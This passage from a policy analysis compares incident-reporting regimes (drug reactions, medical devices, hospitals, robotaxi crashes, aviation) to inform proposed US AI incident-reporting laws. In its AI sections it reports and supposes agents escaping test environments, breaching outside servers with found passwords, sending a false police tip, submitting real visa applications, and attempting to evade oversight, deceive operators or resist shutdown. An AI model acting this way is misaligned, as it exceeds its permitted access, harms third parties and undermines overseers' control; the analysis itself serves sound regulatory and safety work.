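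An event reaches the authority only if the definition covers it and someone notices it, recognizes it as reportable and sends the report. Suppose a definition covers 40 of 100 harmful events, and staff notice half of the 40, recognize half of those as reportable, and report half of the ones they recognize. The authority then receives 5 reports. If lawmakers broaden the definition to cover all 100 and nothing else changes, the authority receives 12 or 13 reports and still misses almost nine in ten events.

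### Drug reactions that doctors don't report

Doctors in many countries can report a suspected reaction to a medicine without proving that the medicine caused it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries to find out how many reactions still go unreported. Each study had searched intensively for reactions among a group of patients, which made it possible to calculate the share that never reached the local, regional or national reporting system. The median was 94 percent, and the middle half of the results lay between 82 and 98 percent.

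That spread makes it hard to estimate the true number of reactions from the reports. If an authority has 60 reports about a drug and 94 percent of reactions go unreported, about 1,000 patients had a reaction. At 82 percent the number is about 330, and at 98 percent it is 3,000.

Doctors don't reliably report even the more serious drug reactions. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80 percent of more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95 percent of all reactions. But in five hospital studies, 95 percent of the more serious reactions went unreported.

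Reporting rates also vary between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 percent of the cases had reached the national monitoring program. At one Australian center, staff had reported about 72 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

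These comparisons depend on how well researchers can count the reactions that happened. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared UK reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0 to 130 percent of the number of hospital cases. A hospital may treat a reaction without recording a drug as the cause, so a figure above 100 percent doesn't necessarily mean that doctors reported too much.

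*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that linked missing reports to what health professionals know and believe. For example, a doctor may think only unusual reactions are worth reporting. Training could change that belief even if the definition of a reportable reaction stayed the same.

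### How publicity raises the count

When most events go unreported, the number of reports can rise sharply without any increase in harm. Suppose a drug harms 1,000 patients a month and doctors report 6 percent of the cases. After a television story about the drug, patients ask about their symptoms and doctors report 12 percent of the same number of cases. The authority now receives 120 reports a month instead of 60.

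In 2007, patients in New Zealand switched to a new version of the thyroid drug Eltroxin with the same active ingredient. The authorities had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. After heavy news coverage, they received more than 1,400 in about 18 months. The new tablets may have caused some of the symptoms, but the coverage also gave patients a reason to blame the tablets for symptoms they would otherwise have ignored.

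AI incidents probably follow the same pattern. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their agents' escapes soon after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. A rise in reports after July 2026 could mean that agents are escaping more often, or just that companies have started searching their logs.

### Device malfunctions that hurt nobody

Makers of medical devices must by law report certain events to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Study of Adverse Events Associated With the Use of Medical Devices* lists these as deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could lead to either if they happened again. The regulation requires a manufacturer to report within 30 days of getting information that reasonably suggests its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The bar is slightly higher for malfunctions, which must be *likely* to cause such harm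 if they recur.

"May have" means that a manufacturer can be required to report without proof that its device caused harm. If a patient dies while using an insulin pump and the pump's log is missing, the company can't rule the pump out and would normally have to report the death. If the pump's alarm fails but the patient notices the problem in time, the company may still have to report, because the same failure could harm a patient who is asleep.

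The malfunction trigger is based on risk, and companies use it often. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers the first reports that manufacturers sent about each event between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Physician's Weekly (2025), 13,587 of these reports concerned deaths, 1,552,268 concerned injuries, and the remaining 2,866,693, or about 65 percent, concerned malfunctions. Manufacturers sent more than 70,000 of these malfunction reports a month on average.

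The deception provision in the American AI laws has produced no publicly known reports. The medical device rule has produced more, partly because hospitals use enormous numbers of devices. The device rule is also easier to apply. An engineer assumes that the fault will recur and judges what it would do to a patient, while an AI developer has to judge whether an event shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

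Even with this broad definition, 13.6 percent of reports, or about 600,000, were late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. More than two-thirds of those arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Late reports and reports with missing or invalid dates together made up nearly 30 percent of the total, according to Schneider (2025), *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. So for roughly 15 percent of the reports, the database doesn't show whether the company met its deadline.

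Three manufacturers sent about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). All manufacturers work under the same definition, so this concentration suggests that particular companies handle complaints poorly, and perhaps that the FDA doesn't enforce the deadline firmly enough. The study can't show how many events manufacturers never reported. An editorial published with the study, quoted by BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), argues for active surveillance, in which authorities themselves look for problems in routine health data.

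### Summary reports that the public couldn't see

The FDA also received too many reports about problems it already understood. In the late 1990s, it began letting some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report on each event. If a company had already explained why a certain surgical stapler sometimes jammed, the FDA would learn little from another report of the same problem.

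But the FDA didn't put these summaries in MAUDE, the public database that doctors and researchers search for device problems. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that companies had filed reports of at least 1.1 million incidents through the program since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, MAUDE showed 84 injuries or malfunctions, while companies had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the program.

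The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released about 5.7 million of the old reports. It had already set up a replacement that lets manufacturers report certain malfunctions in public quarterly summaries but still requires individual reports for deaths and serious injuries.

Manufacturers had told the FDA about the stapler problems, so this wasn't under-reporting in the usual sense. The FDA had found a sensible way to save work, but it withheld the results from people who could have used them. California could make the same mistake, because the public will see only an aggregated, anonymized summary of AI incidents.

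### Hospital staff who didn't see the harm

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence of how people narrow a broad idea of harm in daily work. In July 2025, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published a study of patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people. Reviewers had examined the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 cases in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded these cases.

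HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, follows the events from the medical record to the authorities:

| Stage | Harm events |
|---|---|
| Found by the reviewers | 299 |
| Covered by the hospitals' answers | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital's own systems | 94 |
| Captured, and reportable to a federal or state system | 15 |
| Actually reported as required | 5 |

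Hospitals missed 49 percent of the 266 events, and it was unclear whether they captured another 16 percent, according to Advisory Board (2025). This was still better than in 2012, when HHS OIG found that hospitals missed 86 percent of events.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that hospitals often "applied narrow definitions of harm". For 46 percent of the missed events, staff didn't consider the event harm. They saw it as a known complication or side effect and therefore part of normal care, TechTarget reports. For another 20 percent, they couldn't tell the harm apart from the patient's illness, and for 16 percent they said recording such events wasn't standard practice.

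The same thing could happen at an AI company. Engineers who see agents escape from test environments every week may come to treat escapes as a normal part of testing and not record them as incidents. The company's lawyers would then never consider whether an escape met the legal definition.

Staff had captured all 15 events that hospitals had to report, but reported only 5 of them. Most of the 15 were infections covered by a federal reporting rule. One hospital didn't report an infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, which would have meant it wasn't reportable. The reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

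State rules generally cover only a short list of very serious events, but hospitals reported only one of the eight events that met the criteria. Of the seven unreported events, two had caused permanent harm and two had contributed to a patient's death. These numbers are too small for the exact rates to mean much, and they exclude events that hospitals never captured. If uncaptured events were reportable as often as captured ones, hospitals should have sent the authorities about 36 reports, about 21 more than the captured events alone required, but they sent only 5.

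Nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of falls with major injury and hospitalization, according to the title of a September 2025 report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Such falls are hard to overlook, so vague wording in the reporting rules is unlikely to explain most of the missed reports.

HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on a common definition of patient harm, and both agencies concerned accepted this. It also recommended that hospital inspectors prioritize a rule requiring hospitals to track harm and learn from it. The agency that runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation. HHS OIG can't make another agency's inspectors look for missing reports, and it closed the recommendation unimplemented in November 2025.

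### Robotaxi crashes and the $1,000 threshold

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has tried to leave companies very little to interpret. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report crashes of vehicles equipped with either of two kinds of system. *Automated driving systems* do all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a robotaxi. *Level 2* systems steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

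NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. A crash is reportable only if the vehicle's driving automation system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A company has notice of a crash as soon as it hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency made the definition "both broad and objective" so that companies wouldn't have to make subjective judgments.

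A company can owe up to $27,874 in fines per violation per day, so the maximum for one unreported crash passes California's $1 million limit after 36 days. Fines for a related series of violations can reach about $139 million.

Under a clear rule with large fines, companies reported many minor events. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research group funded by car insurers, a self-driving car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as having crashed. In 43 percent of the collisions that the robotaxi company Waymo reported under the order, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The order required these reports, so they were not defensive reporting.

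NHTSA raised the threshold on June 16, 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the old and new rules:

| Crash | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Either system: someone dies, goes to hospital, or is struck while walking or cycling | Report within 1 day | Report within 5 days |
| Either system: an air bag deploys, with no more serious outcome | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
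| Automated system: a vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Level 2 system: a vehicle needs towing, and none of the other criteria apply | Report within 5 days | Not reportable |
| Automated system: property damage over $1,000 only | Monthly report | Monthly report |
| Automated system: damage of $1,000 or less, and the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Monthly report | Monthly report |
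| Automated system: damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit it | Monthly report | Not reportable |

NHTSA based the change on several years of reading reports. It had found that reports of "fender benders" were less likely to lead to action. Reports of the same crash from two companies added little and sometimes confused its staff. The one-day deadline forced companies to have people available on weekends, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days.

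NHTSA also dropped a rule that made companies file a report every month even when they had no crashes. This reduced paperwork, but it also made it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. Under the old rule, a company hiding a crash would have had to send NHTSA a false statement. NHTSA now relies more on police reports, news stories and complaints to find crashes that companies left out.

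The remaining workload is manageable. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year. It estimates that three-quarters of them take 15 minutes each to review and the rest take two hours each. That comes to about 6,600 hours a year, or the work of a little over three full-time employees.

### Comparing crash counts before and after

Comparing the number of reports before and after the change can give a misleading picture of the new threshold's effect. NHTSA (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes with an automated driving system in use between July 2021 and June 2025, or about 373 a year. NHTSA estimates 5,425 reports of such crashes a year after the change, more than 14 times as many, even though the new rule is narrower.

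The first figure is a count of crashes averaged over four years, for most of which robotaxi fleets were small, while the second is a forecast of reports. A higher threshold can't have caused the increase, so NHTSA must expect far more driving, more crashes per mile or more complete reporting. The totals don't show how much each contributes.

Data on miles driven would help, but the order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size. NHTSA declined to add either requirement in 2026, saying it uses the reports to find defects rather than to compare companies.

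Even with the mileage, a simple crash rate would be misleading, because the new rule excludes some crashes that the old rule counted. Suppose robotaxis drive 50 million miles in the last year of the old rule and have 400 reportable crashes, or 8 per million miles. The next year they drive 150 million miles just as safely and have 1,200 crashes of the same kind, but the new rule excludes a quarter of them, so companies report only 900. The reported rate falls to 6 per million miles, which makes the cars look safer than before. The total number of reports would also be misleading, since it more than doubles and makes the cars look more dangerous when they have only driven more.

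To compare crashes from before and after the reporting criteria narrowed, it is better to apply the new criteria to the old crashes or leave minor crashes out of both periods. IIHS researchers cleaned up the companies' crash reports before comparing robotaxis with human drivers, and Waymo (2025) warns users of its safety data about the change in criteria. A state that broadens its definition of an AI incident will have the opposite problem, because reports will rise even if AI systems behave no worse.

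### What companies can see, and what they leave out

Robotaxi operators can usually detect crashes with the cars' cameras and sensors. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some of the cars send little or no data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes just because it knows about more of them. The order requires a company to update its report when new information arrives, but not to look for it. A company can reduce what it has to report by finding out less, as it can under California's AI law.

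A company can also send a report that leaves out the most important fact. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of another car, operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but didn't mention the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The crash was clearly reportable, so a different definition wouldn't have prevented the omission.

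The order also leaves out near misses. If a robotaxi runs a red light and a cyclist swerves out of the way, the company doesn't have to report it. NHTSA considered adding near misses in 2026 but decided against it because of the extra work. The agency can still investigate a near miss if it hears about it another way, but it depends on somebody else to notice.

### How much a better definition would fix

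The hospital study allows a rough estimate of how much the definition matters. Hospitals missed about 130 of the 266 events, including about 60 that staff didn't consider harm. If a shared definition had corrected all of these judgments, hospitals would have captured about 154 events (58 percent) instead of 94 (35 percent). About four in ten events would still be missing or unaccounted for. In about 26 cases, staff couldn't tell the harm from the illness, and better wording can't help them do that.

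The other failures have different causes:

| Failure | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Doctors don't report most drug reactions | Detection, and busy doctors who often have no duty to report |
| Manufacturers report device problems months late | The companies' own procedures and weak enforcement |
| Stapler malfunctions didn't appear in the public database | A workload measure that kept reports from the public |
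| Hospitals captured reportable events but didn't report them | Confusion about the criteria and weak enforcement |
| Companies reported trivial robotaxi contacts until 2025 | The definition |
| Near misses on the road don't reach NHTSA | The definition |
| Some Level 2 crashes don't reach NHTSA | Detection |

The definition matters most when it deliberately excludes a whole kind of event, as the crash order does with near misses and California's law does with most of the AI incidents of 2026. Reports of those events can become mandatory only if the definition changes. But a company also has to know what its systems are doing before it can report it. Even if the definition had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI couldn't have told California whose agents were responsible until it found out.

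## Designs meant to reduce both errors

When lawmakers change only the harm threshold, they usually reduce one error but increase the other. A lower threshold brings in more events the government needs to know about, but also more it has no need to know about. Other changes to a reporting law can do better, mostly by making it easier to tell whether an event counts or by making a report less burdensome to send.

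Two bills in the US House of Representatives propose several of these changes. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. He thought a separate bill on reporting could win support from both parties and move faster than a broad one, according to PYMNTS. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, also covers audits and safety frameworks.

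Under both bills, developers would report to the Commerce Department. Neither has become law. Moran's bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and the other bill was pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

### Events an engineer can check

A law can list events that leave a clear trace, such as an agent logging in to another organization's server without permission, or someone copying a model's weights. An engineer can confirm either from the records without having to prove harm, work out what the model intended or estimate the risk of a catastrophe. In the reporting model, q is then close to 0 or 1, so a narrow reading of the law is hard to defend and a company gains little by reporting just in case.

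The best evidence comes from NHTSA's robotaxi order, which defined a crash by physical impact, and companies reported even scrapes. The agency later reduced the number of trivial reports by changing a few reporting criteria, without redefining a crash.

A list of reportable events works badly if something on it happens very often. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers behavior "expressing that the model is attempting" to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month, and in one task out of 100,000 an agent tries a password that nobody gave it. The company would have to file 100 reports a month, many of them about attempts that failed. The word "attempting" also raises the question of intent again. A list limited to completed acts would avoid most of these problems, but it would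 miss a serious attempt that failed only by luck.

Moran's bill would also require developers to report things that aren't events, such as capabilities that could materially help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction. A capability has no date, so it is hard to say when the seven-day deadline starts. The developer would also have to judge whether the capability "could pose serious risks". That phrase is about as open to argument as "increased risk" in New York's original law, so a cautious company might report every new model.

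The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition but drops the requirement of death or injury from two parts of it. Stolen weights and loss of control would both be reportable even if no one is hurt. The rule for stolen weights is easy to apply, but the bill doesn't define loss of control. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also uses the phrase without explaining it.

### Less detail for smaller events

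A law can require a full investigation when an event injures someone and only a one-page form when it does little damage. If the short form costs $50,000 instead of $500,000 and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the reporting cutoff falls from 500 percent, at which the company never reports, to 50 percent, even under California's current $1 million fine. A shorter form doesn't help much if the company mainly fears a lawsuit.

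Tiers can also reduce the harm from over-reporting, because officials can use them to decide which reports to read first. Takáts's proposal to charge banks for each report would also discourage doubtful reports, but it would be a mistake in a system that receives almost no reports.

The weakness of tiered reporting is that the company usually picks the tier, so it can put a serious event in the lowest one, where it may go unchecked. An authority can check a random sample of minor reports, but a small sample can easily miss the misfiled ones. If a company has misfiled 5 of 200 minor reports and an official examines 20 of them, the official has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one.

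In Carnegie's November report, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the urgent early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

GovAI would add a top tier of independent investigations into sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach depended on what OpenAI agreed to show them. A legal duty could remove that limit if it gave investigators a right to the evidence.

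### A short notice first

Companies often need weeks to understand an event, but a law can require them to send a brief notice before they finish investigating. Suppose developers find 100 cases in a year in which an agent contacted an outside system without permission, and a month of investigation shows that 20 were serious. If the law requires only a full report on serious cases, the authority learns of those 20 after a month. If developers must also notify the authority within three days of finding any such case, it learns of the 20 serious cases 27 days sooner but also receives 80 notices that developers later withdraw. At an hour each, the 80 extra notices take up two weeks of one official's time.

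This design allows some over-reporting so that reports arrive sooner. Data breach rules already work this way, with a brief first report and details later. The law could require a sentence or two explaining each withdrawal, to stop companies from withdrawing reports to hide a case.

Both federal bills let developers add facts later. Under Moran's, a developer files an initial report within seven days and supplements it as it learns more, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours and lets the developer amend its report. The seven days start when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred, so a developer that is still undecided can argue that the period hasn't begun. The 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion, but it can still dispute whether those facts pointed to loss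 of control. Both deadlines would be harder to postpone if they ran from a plain fact, such as an agent entering an outside system.

The full report also depends on companies having kept the evidence. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep and to make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. A House "kill switch" bill would require companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

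A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the event. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Most of the delay came before detection, so even a deadline of one hour after detection would have shortened it only slightly.

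The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed to California in August would reduce the under-reporting that happens when companies don't look for incidents. In an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, objects that the cost would fall hardest on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. California could limit the duty to large frontier developers, as it already does with other parts of SB 53, but the duty would then not cover small companies, whose models can also break into servers.

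### Quarterly tables

For minor events, a quarterly table may be enough. It could show how many times agents left a test environment, how many reached someone else's system, and how long the developer took to notice. If a short form for each event costs $50,000, a company with 80 minor events a year would spend $4 million on forms. Four tables at $100,000 each would cost $400,000, and officials would read four documents instead of 80.

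SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both call for quarterly summaries from large developers, but these cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and don't have to include incidents. Moran's bill doesn't provide for summaries of minor events either.

Summaries can hide a serious event among routine ones, so the law would have to specify which events always need their own report. They can also hide the pattern from everyone except the regulator, as the medical device summaries did. Publishing the totals would prevent that.

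The law could also require developers to file the table even when it is empty, so that they couldn't hide an incident just by staying silent. NHTSA dropped a similar monthly requirement to reduce paperwork, but ten AI developers would send only 40 tables a year.

### How aviation gets reports of near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

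The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which can't punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read each report and may call the person who sent it. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date. NASA publishes many of the anonymous accounts in a searchable database and alerts the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

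FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports for enforcement, unless they concern an accident or a crime. The FAA can still find out about a mistake in another way, such as from radar, and record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence;
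- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Unlike most reporting laws, which penalize silence, this system rewards reporting. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, and the FAA has a 10 percent chance of noticing and would then suspend the pilot's license for 30 days. A pilot who stays silent faces an expected suspension of three days. Filling in the form takes perhaps half an hour and can spare the pilot that suspension, so the pilot has a good reason to report even though no law requires it.

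As a side effect, people send reports mainly to protect themselves. NASA can cope because its analysts read every report but study only some in depth. The totals can't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. Airline accidents in the United States have become much rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems have also improved, so nobody can attribute the decline to the reports alone.

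An AI version of NASA's reporting system might work better for employees than for companies. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but if a company had reported a thousand agents attacking Hugging Face, readers could have narrowed it down to a few developers even with the name removed. An engineer who watched an agent nearly escape could be easier to keep anonymous, at least at a large company. Wei and Heim's case studies also cover, among other differences, whether the agency that receives the reports regulates the industry.

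Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend that governments combine mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Another House bill would create a voluntary system for reporting AI "flaws", which include accidents, misuse and vulnerabilities, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333*. Such a broad definition does less harm in a voluntary system because nobody faces a fine for misreading it.

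Mandatory near-miss reporting needs a tighter definition. Moran's bill would cover harm that was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by luck or someone else's actions. A developer may have to report if its agent is about to enter a hospital's network when the hospital's server crashes, but this part of the bill doesn't apply if the developer's own monitor stops the agent. This limit keeps the number of reports down, but the government would learn less about how often safeguards barely work, and developers would have a reason to credit their safeguards in doubtful cases.

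### Safe harbors and negligence

A candid report may describe what failed, and what engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends pilot programs for safe harbors, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also argues for protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

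Moran's bill would largely prevent reports from being used against the developers that file them. Nobody could use a report, or material created only to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer. Governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. A developer would also remain liable for the incident if someone could prove the case from other evidence.

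These protections lower R, perhaps by more than a shorter form would. But they have none of aviation's exclusions for deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. If a developer knowingly tested a dangerous model on a network with no working barrier, and the model broke into a bank, the developer could report everything and a prosecutor would have to build the case without the report. The logs would still exist, but lawyers could argue for years over which evidence came from the report.

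California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own statement that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If the state had learned this only from reports protected by Moran's bill, it couldn't have used the information in the case.

A safe harbor with sensible conditions can still fail if officials don't enforce them, as happened in aviation. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines for violations they disclose themselves, as long as they stop the violation immediately and fix its cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks. According to the FAA, Southwest then flew those planes another 1,451 times before inspecting them, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, after two of its inspectors had raised the case, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

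A narrower safe harbor for AI companies could cancel the penalty for an honest mistake that a company reports promptly and corrects. It could exclude deliberate conduct, serious injuries and repeated failures of the same kind. These exclusions would leave companies some reason to hide their worst incidents, so a penalty for failing to report would still be necessary.

### Who can change the definition

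Any list of reportable events written in 2026 will miss some. A regulator with the power to revise the list can add a new kind of event after it first occurs, and drop one that produces useless reports. But frequent changes would make companies unsure again about what counts, and industry groups would lobby over every revision.

Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce add new categories, but doesn't mention removing any that Congress has listed. If the items on dangerous capabilities produced too many reports, the Secretary could issue guidance, but probably couldn't delete them. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary who could raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers. Its section on rulemaking doesn't include the definition of an incident.

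Leaving the definition to a regulator can also delay the reporting system. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that the law still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A safer approach is to put a usable list of reportable incidents in the statute and let the regulator improve it.

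### How the proposals compare

| Design | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that need no proof of harm | Stolen weights; loss of control | Listed behaviors, stolen weights, dangerous capabilities | Near misses, including during training, testing and internal use |
| Response matched to severity | Notice to police within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Faster report if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Independent investigation of serious events |
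| Short notice, details later | Within 72 hours; amendable | Within 7 days; supplements required | Early reporting, without set stages |
| Summaries of minor events | No | No | No |
| Near misses | No separate category | If only luck or outsiders prevented serious harm | Yes |
| Protection for reports | Limits on who can read them | Broad limits on use in court and by regulators | Pilot safe harbors |

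Both bills also count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a long violation can lead to a much larger fine. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million a day, and Moran's bill allows up to $2 million. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites a POLITICO report on another House bill with fines of up to $20 million a day.

After 30 days without a report, the maximum fines would be $30 million, $60 million and $600 million. If a report costs $500,000 and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the reporting cutoffs would be about 17, 8 and 0.8 percent. Fines of that size, combined with an undefined phrase such as "loss of control", could lead companies to report defensively, which California has avoided. Moran's bill reduces this risk a little by requiring the Secretary to consider good-faith efforts when setting a fine.

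### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The federal government made its own demand before Congress acted on either bill. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had hacked its systems.

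The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up that week, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement and noted that it didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalize a company that stayed silent.

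The statement doesn't define an incident either. A company can't tell whether it must report a failed login or only a successful break-in, or whether "immediately" counts from the event or its discovery. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the task force, later threatened to use tools such as export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat could make a cautious company report far too much. Another company might doubt that the demand is legally binding and carry on as before.

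The task force put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process, Hoefer writes. On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' definition of a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises its operator's limits or human oversight by doing so. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

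The voluntary practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ask companies to share incidents and near misses with centers at the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. Actions that an attacker causes, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page, don't count as uninstructed, so a company may have to investigate before it can classify an event. Because the practices are voluntary, misclassifying an event carries no fine.

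On October 17, task force head Jay Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from its creation, until about February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. In early November, Michael promised that within a week or two he would set out the existing laws that apply to AI labs (Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

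*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by Emergent, which sells AI software tools, reports that the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If this is correct, the protection will depend heavily on the details, and no finished reporting process appears to be public yet.

### One breach under five texts

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased model finds security flaws. The model gets out of the test network, logs in to an accounting firm's server with a password it found, and reads confidential client files. Nobody gets hurt, the files stay intact, and the model records its actions accurately in its log.

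| Text | Must the developer report? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | None on these facts; deceiving the developer could change the answer |
| OpenAI's proposed wording | Not by itself | Whether lawmakers would attach a duty to report |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, within 72 hours | What "loss of control" means |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, within 7 days | Whether the exclusion for evaluations applies |
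| Federal practices of October 2026 | No, but they ask it to share the information | Whether the actions were "significant" |

SB 53's loss-of-control provision covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The deception provision doesn't apply either, because the model hid nothing from its developer.

OpenAI's wording closely describes this breach, since it covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. But in the passage that Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks California to require monitoring for such conduct and doesn't mention reporting it to the state. If lawmakers adopted only that sentence, the developer would have to watch for the breach but wouldn't have to report it. To require a report, lawmakers would also have to add this conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident.

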